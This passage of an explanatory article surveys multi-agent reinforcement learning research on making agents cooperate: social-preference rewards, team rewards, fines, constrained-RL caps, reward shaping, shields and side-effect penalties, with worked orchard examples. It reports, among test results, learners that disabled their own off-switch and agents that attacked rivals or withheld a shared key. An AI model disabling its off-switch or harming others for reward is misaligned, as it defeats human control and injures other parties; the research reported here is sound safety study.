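DeepMind's networks were tiny, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, or roughly 34,000 adjustable numbers if every layer was fully connected. The smallest language model in Johnson's experiment has 124 million. Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, which is enough to show that size can have opposite effects in different games, but not to predict what a much larger network would do in either. They add that this kind of learning resembles how animals form habits, so their model covers only cooperation that arises from habit, not from deliberation.

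Gathering also had only two players. The orchard calculation suggests that attacks bring less reward in larger groups, but agents may still attack. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for training very large numbers of agents, includes a food-gathering game in which agents can kill each other. Trained agents first rushed to the food, then tried to kill any agent that came close. Perolat and colleagues' agents also came to rely on the beam in a group of twelve.

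In all of these games, the designers gave the agents a weapon. The experiments therefore show when agents will use a harmful action they already have, but can't show whether an agent would work out that it could do harm with something meant for another purpose.

The most important limit may be that the agents in Gathering did not remember what a rival had done or consider how it might respond. In 2017, Leibo told Bloomberg News that it would be interesting to let agents reason about others' beliefs and goals. Wang and colleagues took a step in that direction with an agent that watches the last 50 states of the game, uses a second network to estimate how cooperative its rival is, and then plays slightly more cooperatively than that. Two such agents reached full cooperation in Gathering even when both began by defecting. But the researchers wrote the rule of reciprocity themselves, and they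 produced the cooperative policy by rewarding agents for their rival's apples. The result shows that reciprocity can work in Gathering, but it doesn't show that agents rewarded only for their own apples would discover it.

Other researchers have trained purely self-interested agents to cooperate by building them to take account of how others learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents base their actions on long histories that contain traces of the other agents' learning, and they reach high returns in several standard dilemmas, including one that requires coordination over many steps. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) argues that agents don't need special machinery to model each other's learning. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be extorted, because the partner can act in ways that leave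 the agent better off giving in. When two agents try to extort each other, the pressure makes both more cooperative.

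## Training experiments that gave agents guilt, envy or concern for others

Agents that take account of how others learn can come to cooperate even though each earns reward only for itself. A more direct approach is to make the reward function take the other agents into account. In 2017 Loukides thought nobody had built a "guilt module". The following year, DeepMind researchers published one that consisted of a single term in a formula.

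A social preference is a term in an agent's reward that depends on how other agents fare. Somebody has to write the term, decide how much weight it gets and supply the data it needs, such as how many apples each rival has collected. "Guilt" lowers an agent's reward when it gets ahead of others, and "envy" lowers it when the agent falls behind. Training treats these losses like any other loss of reward, so they don't imply that the agent experiences anything. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) call the two terms "reductionist models" of envy and guilt.

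A strong argument for social preferences is that they cover harms the designer didn't think of. Deleting the beam from Gathering prevents one kind of harm, while adding the rival's apples to the reward, which the stated goal left out, covers every action that leaves the rival with fewer apples, including blocking its path or stripping its part of the map. Whether this prevents an attack depends on the weight given to the rival's apples, and the weight needed depends on how scarce apples are.

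### How much concern is enough

In the orchard with *L* = 0.4, an attack raises the attacker's harvest over 35 steps from 7 apples to 8.75 and cuts the victim's from 7 to 3.5. Suppose the attacker's reward is its own apples plus *w* times its rival's. An attack then adds 1.75 to the reward through the attacker's own apples and subtracts 3.5*w* through its rival's, so attacking lowers the attacker's reward when *w* is above 0.5.

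With *L* = 0.3, an attack moves 2.25 apples from the victim to the attacker and wastes none. So at *w* = 1 the agent is indifferent between peace and attack, and it prefers peace only if it values its rival's apples more than its own.

Guilt works in a similar way. Suppose an agent loses *β* for every apple it is ahead of its rival. At *L* = 0.4, peace between equals is still worth 7 because neither agent is ahead. An attacker finishes 5.25 apples ahead, so attacking is worth 8.75 − 5.25*β*, which is less than 7 when *β* is above 1/3. At *L* = 0.3, the threshold is 1/2.

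| Supply *L* | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss | Concern *w* must exceed | Guilt *β* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.875 | 4.375 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The guilt thresholds are lower only because of how the formula works. An agent that is ahead and loses *β* per apple of lead values its own apples at 1 − *β* and its rival's at *β*. With a guilt weight of 1/3, it therefore values its rival's apples half as much as its own, which is the same as a concern of 0.5. When the agent is behind, guilt has no effect, but concern still does.

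Both thresholds rise as apples become scarcer. If the grower tests her two picking machines at *L* = 0.4 and settles on a concern of 0.6, they have no reason to attack each other until the supply falls below about 0.39. Wang and colleagues trained peaceful players in their version of Gathering with a weight of 0.5, which would not be enough in the orchard in a poor year.

The term also counts only apples. Removing the victim from the game for 25 steps affects the attacker's reward only through the apples the victim fails to collect. If the grower had a third machine that pruned the trees and collected no apples, this kind of concern would not protect that machine.

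### Envy and self-defence

Two equal agents at peace collect the same number of apples, so an envy term doesn't change their choice. It matters when one of them is slower. Suppose peace gives the slower agent 5 apples and its rival 9, while an attack still gives the slower agent 8.75 and the rival 3.5. If the slower agent is selfish, it gains 3.75 by attacking. If it also loses 1 for every apple by which it trails, peace is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and its gain from attacking rises to 7.75.

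Guilt would need a weight of about 1.5 to offset envy this strong, but with any weight above 1, an agent in the lead would increase its reward by throwing away its own apples. The underlying problem is that the formula penalises every gap, even when it exists because one agent picks faster. *Fairness over Equality* aims to correct the incentives that inequity aversion creates in games where the agents differ.

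Guilt by itself can also stop an agent from defending itself. An agent that goes on picking while its rival attacks gets 3.5 apples. If it fights back, it has an even chance of getting 8.75 apples or none, an average of 4.375, so a selfish agent fights. Guilt makes winning worth less to the agent, because the winner finishes 8.75 apples ahead. Above a guilt weight of 0.2, the agent does better to give in. It takes a weight of 1/3 to stop the agent from starting a fight, so any guilt strong enough to do that also stops it from fighting back.

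Adding envy can fix this. With a guilt weight just above 1/3 and an envy weight above about 2/3, an agent will fight back, because giving in would leave it far behind. Among equals, the right mixture produces an agent that defends itself but doesn't attack. (This assumes the agents compare harvests after every round. Over many rounds, wins and losses would partly cancel, and guilt would matter less.) The same mixture still leads a slow agent to attack a fast one.

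### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for human behaviour. It combines guilt and envy under the name inequity aversion. The utility of agent *i* is

$$U_i = r_i-\alpha_i B_i-\beta_i A_i$$

where *r* is its own payoff, α is its envy weight and β is its guilt weight. To find *B*, take how far the agent is behind each of the other players, count zero for any player it is not behind, and average the results. *A* is the same kind of average for how far it is ahead.

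Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs. In a game of 1,000 steps, agents eat at different moments, so an agent would look rich on the step when it ate an apple and no richer than anybody else on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade:

$$e_i^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_i^{t-1}+r_i^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 at first and about half after seven steps, and its contributions over all steps would add up to 10. Since a single apple counts many times, even a small weight can have a large effect. The researchers got their best results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Because of the repeated counting, these weights can't be compared with the thresholds in the orchard. The researchers also let each agent see every agent's running total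 at every step.

Groups of five agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the river that feeds it is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and an agent has to leave the field to clear it, which earns no reward. The river starts out too dirty for any apples to grow, so if every agent waits for another to clean it, none of them gets any apples. In Harvest, agents have to leave some apples unpicked to preserve the supply.

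Agents in both games also have a beam, but it imposes a fine instead of removing the target. A successful shot reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about shirking and overuse than about the removal of rivals.

Selfish learners did badly in both games. When all five agents had guilt, they solved Cleanup, and two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste. Envy did not produce this improvement. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it creates apples for others to eat. An envious agent has a reason to fine those who are ahead, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

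In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Hughes and colleagues think the signal was too noisy because it depended on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. Envy helped much more. A single envious agent among the five was enough to make the supply of apples last, because it fined agents that took too much. But each successful fine destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide, and the fines used up much of what the group had gained. Hughes and colleagues call this kind of cooperation "grossly inefficient" and note that people in laboratory games also lose a lot to punishment.

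The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest. An agent that overharvests gains immediately and suffers much later, so it has difficulty learning that one leads to the other. A social preference can reduce its reward, or provoke a fine, as soon as it overharvests. Part of the success therefore came from warning agents early about their own future losses, and might not carry over to a game like Gathering, where the attacker never suffers for attacking.

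Three small two-player games show more directly what each term does. The players are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, a player that starts with all the apples can send its uneaten ones to the other. Agents with guilt did this significantly more often than selfish agents, even though they could only lose apples by doing it. In another, a player with half as many apples as its neighbour can make the neighbour's remaining apples disappear, but doesn't get any of them. The original reward gave agents no reason to press that button, and the selfish agents did not press it. The envious agents did, so here the social preference caused the harm.

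Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". The orchard calculation also suggests that guilty agents can be exploited, since an agent with enough guilt to keep the peace does best by giving in when a selfish rival attacks.

### One reward for the whole team

If the grower sets *w* to 1 for both machines, each machine's reward is the total harvest. Neither can then gain from an attack that raises its own harvest but not the total, and the grower no longer has to choose weights for guilt or envy.

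However, a team reward doesn't always rule out an attack. At *L* = 0.3, the orchard yields 10.5 apples over 35 steps whether the agents share it or one removes the other, so the team reward gives them no reason to prefer sharing. In Harvest, a team reward could even favour excluding others, since tagging helped groups recover from overharvesting in Perolat and colleagues' experiments.

Team rewards also make learning harder, because an agent has to work out which part of the shared reward came from its own actions. This problem is called credit assignment. Suppose each team member has a 20% chance of picking an apple at every step. Over 25 steps, an agent's four teammates collect 20 apples on average, but the number typically varies by about 4 in either direction, so one extra apple from the agent's own effort is hard to detect. With a single teammate, the typical variation would be only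 2, so credit assignment gets harder as the team grows.

An agent that is standing still may also receive reward just because a teammate has eaten an apple. Hughes and colleagues call this spurious reward. They also mention the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned to do the job, a second agent that tries things out may get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do very little.

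Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tested a shared reward in Cleanup. They trained pairs of agents on the average of both agents' rewards, and in all ten trials one agent cleaned while the other ate. In a hard version of the game, where the cleaning beam fails half the time, these pairs earned a total of about 180 points per game. That was more than the 120 earned by selfish pairs, but well below what two cleaners could achieve. Poor credit assignment may not be the only reason for the shortfall. A team reward doesn't depend on who does the work, so it doesn't discourage one agent from free riding while the other works.

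Methods for estimating how much each agent contributed to a team's reward are most useful when one designer controls the whole team. Hughes and colleagues point out that agents in realistic settings may not have access to the group's total reward, for instance because others keep their rewards private.

### Concern combined with fairness

Wei and colleagues' own solution combines concern for the other agent with a dislike of inequality. For two agents, the formula is

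$$u=\bigl(s\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-s)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}$$

where *s* is the weight the agent gives its own reward. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, unequal outcomes become worth less than equal ones with the same average.

In the orchard with *L* = 0.3, peace and attack are both worth 5.25 when *s* is 0.5 and ρ is 1. Lowering ρ to 0.2 leaves peace at 5.25 but reduces the attack to about 4.84, so the agent prefers peace without having to value its rival above itself. Wei and colleagues also apply the formula to the rewards agents later collect rather than those they have already received, so an agent that is busy cleaning isn't counted as poor if it is about to eat.

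In the hard version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in nine of ten trials when they had the combined preference, compared with two of ten when they had inequity aversion. Pairs with the combined preference earned about 310 points per game, compared with 140 for inequity aversion. The gap was smaller in the normal version, where both agents cleaned in six trials with the combined preference and three with inequity aversion. In Harvest, the combined preference earned a total of 720, compared with 430 for inequity aversion and 490 for selfish agents. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence for the ranking.

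The successful agents in Cleanup gave their partner's reward more than twice the weight of their own (0.7 and 0.3). But agents that gave almost no weight to their own reward divided both the apples and the cleaning much less evenly. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free riders. Since both agents in a pair had the same preferences, the experiment doesn't show how they would do with a selfish partner.

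### Estimating what others receive

All of these agents read a number that they would rarely be able to see outside a simulation, namely the reward another agent has just received. Two companies that build driverless cars have no reason to show each other their reward functions. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replace that number with an estimate. It works as follows:

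1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. During training, it also receives the observations and actions of the other agents, but not their rewards.
3. It applies its own prediction to their experience, which in effect asks what it would have earned in their place.
4. It uses these estimates for concern or inequity aversion, either by adding them to its reward or by adjusting how strongly each action counts in learning.

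The inequity-averse version also estimates the rewards the other agents are about to get, for the same reason that Wei and colleagues' method looks ahead. The table compares this version with agents that could read the true rewards. The totals are averages over eight training runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

| Training reward | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
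|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Concern, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Concern, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

The bottom row for Cleanup is the best evidence in favour of social preferences. Each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The poorest agent earned about as much as a whole group of selfish agents combined.

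The group with concern based on true rewards produced the largest total of the five in Cleanup, but its poorest agent got nothing. A designer who looked only at the total would still have chosen this group. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. An agent that values the others' apples highly has a reason to keep cleaning even if it never eats.

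Inequity aversion worked better with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because true rewards make an agent that has just eaten appear far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating altogether, so the researchers had to use a weak one. If this is right, the advantage came mainly from looking ahead, not from replacing the true rewards. The researchers did not test the explanation directly.

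In Harvest, social preferences often made results worse. The average of −1,935 for inequity aversion can only come from fines, so the agents must have been shooting at one another. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at one that is ahead, and with true rewards it can see the gap at every step. Results varied widely between runs, so the average is a poor guide to a typical one. Agents with concern for others based on true rewards scored three times the selfish group's total, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 points.

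The poorest agent in Harvest did worse under each of the four social preferences than in a group of selfish learners. It did best, at 31 points, in a control group whose agents ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled. With nine agents instead of seven, all but one of the methods with a social preference collapsed, and the worst average total was −12,818.

A third game, Escape Room, shows that cooperation can depend on the same agents losing every time. An agent at the door can leave and earn 10 only if three of the five agents pull a lever at the same moment, and those three each lose 1. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best of the agents with social preferences reached the highest possible total of 17, but the same three agents lost 1 in every episode and the same two earned 10.

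Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a record of past returns, which reduced the reward for further gains for any agent that had been ahead. In one version this raised the poorest agent from a loss of 1 to an average gain of about 1.3 per episode, but the group's total fell to about 13. The agents would now share the job but had no way to coordinate whose turn it was. Exactly three agents pulled at the first step in only 18% of episodes, the rate expected if they had chosen independently.

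Estimating another agent's reward from one's own assumes that both value the same things. To break this assumption, the researchers doubled the value of an apple for two of the five agents in Cleanup. The poorest agent still ended with more points when the inequity-averse agents used estimates (224) than when they used true rewards (117). But none of the methods gave the two agents more or fewer apples because they valued apples differently, even when the other agents could see the difference. The test therefore couldn't show whether estimating others' rewards from one's own would mislead an agent that did respond to such differences.

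The successful version also depended on each agent seeing the whole map. When agents saw only a 15-by-15-cell square, the inequity-averse group earned nothing in Cleanup. These agents still estimated each other's current rewards as accurately as before, but their forecasts of each other's future earnings caused the failure. Adding such forecasts to agents that knew the true rewards also destroyed their cooperation.

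### When concern rests on a wrong guess

In many settings an agent has even less information, because others want different things and it can only watch their behavior. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how to infer both what agents want for themselves and how much they care about others. They represent this concern as a weight that is positive for an agent that wants to help others, zero for a selfish agent and negative for one that wants to harm others.

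An agent's own goals are hard to separate from its attitude toward others. A cook standing in front of the only cooking pot may want to cook, or he may want to get in a colleague's way. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can tell which by watching each agent in two different groups, provided that the groups differ enough and the agents behave roughly as the paper's model of rational choice predicts. The observer can then recover the exact weight an agent gives to others' rewards, and the agent's own rewards up to a constant.

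The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen with three chefs who work two at a time and are slightly hostile to each other. A program used records of the chefs at work to infer each chef's reward. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner and set how much it should care about the remaining chef's inferred reward. When the program had seen all three pairings, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards, at every level of concern they tried.

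An existing method, given data from only one pairing, inferred the wrong rewards. As the researchers increased the AI's intended concern, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the AI was pursuing outcomes the chef didn't want. Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that models tuned to "be kind" may behave like adversaries. When they restricted their own method to one pairing, with the same total amount of data, it had the same weakness, and its error in how well the chef fared was about 13 times as large.

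## Penalties, prohibitions and limits on side effects

The AI partner in the simulated kitchen did harm because it was wrong about what the chef wanted. A designer can avoid that risk by restricting the agent's conduct and leaving its motives alone. She can penalize harmful acts, limit them or prohibit them. In the simplest cases she doesn't need to know what the rival wants, but she needs to know which acts are harmful and, if she sets a penalty, how much the agent could gain from them.

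### A fine for each tag

In Harvest, agents fined one another with the beam. Suppose the designer instead writes the fine into the reward function, so that an agent loses 2 apples' worth of reward each time it tags its rival. In the orchard with *L* = 0.4 and a removal time of 25 steps, an attack gains the agent 1.75 apples. The fine turns that gain into a loss of 0.25, so the agent leaves its rival alone.

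If the removal time is 250 steps, the same fine does not deter an attack. The attacker collects 0.35 × 250 = 87.5 apples, while a peaceful agent collects 0.2 × 260 = 52 over the whole period. The attack gains 35.5 apples, or 33.5 after the fine. At this supply, a removal of *N* steps gains 0.15*N* − 2 apples before the fine, so a fine of 2 deters only removals of up to 26 steps.

Whether a fine deters attacks also depends on the harvest. With a removal time of 25 steps, an attack gains more than 2 apples when *L* is between about 0.27 and 0.385. A 2-apple fine chosen at *L* = 0.4 would therefore stop working in a slightly worse year. It would work again in a very bad year, when an attack would gain too few apples to be worth the fine.

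The designer could instead penalize each step the rival is away. Whatever the supply, an agent alone in the orchard gains at most 0.175 more apples per step than it would by sharing, which is half its top picking speed. A penalty of 0.175 per step therefore deters every attack in the model. This figure is easy to find because the model specifies what each agent can pick. For a real machine, the designer would have to estimate the most it could gain by disabling another, which is hard if she hasn't imagined how it might do so.

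A fine on every tag also discourages self-defence. An agent that fights back against an attacker gets 4.375 apples on average and is fined half the time. If the fine is 2, that leaves 3.375, which is less than the 3.5 it would get by giving in. This does no harm if every player faces the same fine, since nobody attacks. But a rival that isn't fined can exploit the agent as easily as it could exploit one with guilt.

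A penalty must also vary with what the agent does. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained language models on games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a small version of poker. They deducted penalties from the models' scores for being exploitable, colluding and harming others. Their training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces what the better ones did. If two attempts score 8.75 and 7, deducting 2 from both leaves the difference at 1.75, so the penalty doesn't affect what the model learns. In a preliminary test with this kind of penalty, the models were no harder to exploit after 100 training steps.

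### A cap on harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on harm and lets the training procedure find the price. The agent's task is to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where *J*_R is the total reward that policy π can expect, *J*_C is the total harm it can expect to cause, and *d* is the most harm the designer will tolerate. A common method turns this into a single quantity to maximise, *J*_R − λ(*J*_C − *d*). The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of harm. After each round of training, the procedure adjusts it:

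$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty per unit of harm rises when the agent causes more harm than the cap allows and falls when it causes less.

Suppose the grower tolerates one tag in ten 35-step rounds, so *d* is 0.1 tags per round, and η is 0.5. The penalty starts at zero and the agent attacks in every round, so each adjustment adds 0.45. After four adjustments the penalty is 1.8, which is more than the agent gains from an attack, and the agent stops. The penalty then falls by 0.05 per adjustment until it is less than the gain from an attack. The agent attacks again, the penalty rises by 0.45, and the cycle repeats. If the agent always finds its best policy before the next adjustment, it ends up attacking about a tenth of the time. With a removal time of 250 steps, the penalty would keep rising and pass 35.5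 after 79 adjustments, even though nobody had calculated that figure in advance.

No fixed fine could produce one attack in ten rounds, because the agent attacks every time if the fine is below 1.75 and never attacks if it is higher. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for the small problem of minimizing cos *x* while keeping sin *x* below a limit, with *x* between 0 and π/2. If the penalty on sin *x* has a weight below 1, the best choice is π/2, which breaks the limit. If the weight is above 1, the best choice is 0, which stays far below the limit but gives the worst possible cos *x*. No weight gives the right answer, which lies between 0 and π/2.

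Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on practical grounds. In one case, a designer who wanted to remove at least half of a neural network's connections needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty. They add that it is easier to hold people to a cap. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They recommend caps for non-negotiable requirements but acknowledge that a system can meet a cap in training and break it on new data.

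In the orchard, for example, machines trained in a year when apples are plentiful never attack, so the penalty for an attack is still zero when a year with few apples comes.

### What a cap needs

A cap requires a measure of harm and a tolerable level of it. If the measure counts tags, removing a rival for 250 steps counts the same as removing it for 25. Counting the steps a rival spends out of the game would fix this, but would miss the harm to a rival that is still in the orchard and can't reach the apples. When nobody can write down a suitable measure, a system may be able to learn one from people's preferences, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes. The learned measure then replaces *J*_C, and the penalty weight adjusts as before.

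The level matters because a cap on total harm permits any harm that fits under it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent can break a safety rule at particular steps and still keep its total below the limit. The grower's agent does this when it attacks once in ten rounds. If she set *d* to zero, the price would never fall.

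When several agents share a cap, the training procedure must also determine which of them to correct. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) studied three simulated robots that push a package to a goal together without letting it touch an obstacle. If the package is about to hit the obstacle, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two carry on. Penalising all three equally can leave them deadlocked. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the package's clearance over the whole run and divides the penalty in proportion. The table gives the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

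| Training method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Cap, same penalty for all | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Cap, divided penalty (SafeDiSTL) | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The ordinary cap made the robots touch the obstacle less often, but it interfered with the task so much that they reached the goal without touching the obstacle slightly less often than robots with no cap. Dividing the penalty helped a lot, but robots with the divided penalty still reached the goal much less often than the uncapped ones. With three obstacles, they reached it without touching any obstacle in only 3.5% of trials.

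In a traffic simulation where agents control how many vehicles enter a crowded central area, the cap reduced task performance less. The SafeDiSTL agents completed 71.4% as many trips as the uncapped agents and cut the time above the crowding limit to 0.3% of the uncapped level. Two other capped methods also reduced crowding but completed less than half as many trips as the uncapped agents.

All of these agents were teammates, and none could gain by harming another. When agents compete, each one's best policy depends on what the others do within their own limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests that the aim may then be a "safe equilibrium", such as an ordinary equilibrium that also respects the constraints. The SafeDiSTL results give an idea of how much performance a team loses under a cap, but they don't show how well a cap would restrain two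 agents competing for the same apples.

### Extra rewards that change nothing

Designers also use reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. This result explains why some penalties for tagging would have no lasting effect.

The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every situation a number. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

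$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting situation, because the agent loses on leaving a situation what it gained on entering it. In a game that ends, this requires the potential to be zero at the end. Since every policy starts in the same situation, all their totals change by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

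Suppose the grower sets the potential at 2 when the rival is in the orchard and 0 when it is away. An agent that tags its rival immediately loses 2, which looks like a penalty, but it gets the 2 back when the rival returns. With a discount factor below 1, the returned 2 is worth less because it comes later, but while the rival is away the agent avoids a small penalty that applies at every step the rival is present. These two effects cancel exactly, so the attack still gains 1.75 apples, or 35.5 with the longer removal.

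Shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy can't remove tagging where tagging is the best policy. An effective fine has to change which policy is best, and it can because the agent never gets the lost reward back. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based additions are the only ones guaranteed to preserve the best policy. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to additions that weren't potential-based, and Krakovna and colleagues explain the circling boat in the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the best policies unchanged.

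The theorem concerns a single learner. Devlin and Kudenko extended it to several learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showing that shaping preserves the game's equilibria. With *L* = 0.4 and no later rounds, mutual attack is the orchard's only equilibrium, and shaping can't add another. With *L* = 0.6, the orchard is a Stag Hunt, so mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, so it could lead them to learn peace where they might have learned to fight.

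### Removing the beam, and what could replace it

A designer who prohibits an action doesn't have to work out how large a penalty it needs. If she deletes the beam, as Loukides advised, the agent can't attack, whether an attack would have gained it 1.75 apples or 35.5. If the beam has legitimate uses, she can instead put a filter between the agent's policy and its actions.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) tests filters of this kind, known as shields. A person writes rules that estimate how likely each action is to be safe. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by that estimate, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of firing, and the rules give firing a 10% chance of being safe and every other action a 100% chance. The shield cuts the probability of firing to 0.04/(0.04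 + 0.60), or about 6%. If the rules rate firing as certainly unsafe, the probability drops to zero.

Chatterji and Acar report fewer violations and more cooperation in several games, including a Stag Hunt on a grid. Shielding only some of the agents could also make the group safer. They guarantee that a shielded group is on average at least as safe as an unshielded one, but not that it is safe at every step. The guarantee also covers only written rules.

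An agent that can't shoot may still have other ways to keep a rival from the apples. If the orchard has a narrow entrance, an agent standing there can shut its rival out while still reaching some of the trees. With *L* = 0.4, sharing gets the agent 0.2 apples per step, about 57% of its full picking speed, so blocking gets it more apples if it can pick faster than that from the entrance. With *L* = 0.3, it only has to beat 43%. Blocking may even work better than shooting, because it takes no time to aim and lasts as long as the agent stays put.

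*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of serious harm without any weapon. Two agents each have to build a box in a factory and then leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. Each agent loses 1 point per step, so finishing faster earns a higher score. An agent rewarded only for its own speed finishes with −24 points and leaves with the key. The other agent can't complete its task and ends with −123.

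Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and saved the second agent 90. The selfish agent had no use for the key and gained nothing from the other's failure. A designer listing forbidden actions would probably include shooting and might include blocking a gate, but she could easily forget about leaving with a key.

### Penalising effects instead of acts

Side-effect penalties are meant to cover such cases without listing them. A side effect is a change to the world, or to others' prospects, that the stated goal does not include. The difficulty is detecting harmful changes without specifying them in advance.

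Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones, which can be random. It learns how well it could do on each auxiliary goal if it pursued that goal from now on. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes these prospects, compared with doing nothing:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

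Here *R* is the main reward, *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. For example, suppose an agent could score 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another if it waits, but 7 and 8 if it pushes a crate. The changes add up to 5, which is about 0.31 when divided by 16, the total for waiting. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.21.

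The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that stays able to achieve many random goals will often also preserve what its designer cares about, without being told what that is.

The researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to do its job without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests, while the full version of the method passed all five. Five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate world. A simpler version, which didn't use a model to look several steps ahead, disabled the off-switch because the effect appeared only later.

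With λ above 1, the agent was too cautious to finish the game. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, but it also ended the game and any chance of auxiliary rewards, which brought a penalty of λ. A fixed λ has the same weakness as a fixed fine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the method to adjust λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

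The penalty covers only what the agent itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include others by giving the agent a set of guesses about other agents' prospects. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward equal to those expected prospects multiplied by a caring weight. Researchers built a similar concern for others into agents for Cleanup and Harvest, but based it on what others had just received rather than on what they would be able to achieve.

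In a version of the key experiment where both agents act at once, a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return the key. The first agent then scored −25 and the other −33. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, and they swapped scores. The total stayed the same, so the extra concern only changed which agent had to wait.

Concern for others can also lead to unwanted interference. In another example, one agent hates it when others walk through its garden. A second agent that cares about this a little takes a longer route. If it cares ten times as much, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too. A version of the reward that counts losses to others but gives no credit for their gains is meant to discourage such meddling. When several agents want to play with a doll, an agent with this reward leaves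 the doll where it found it, because moving it closer to some would put it further from another.

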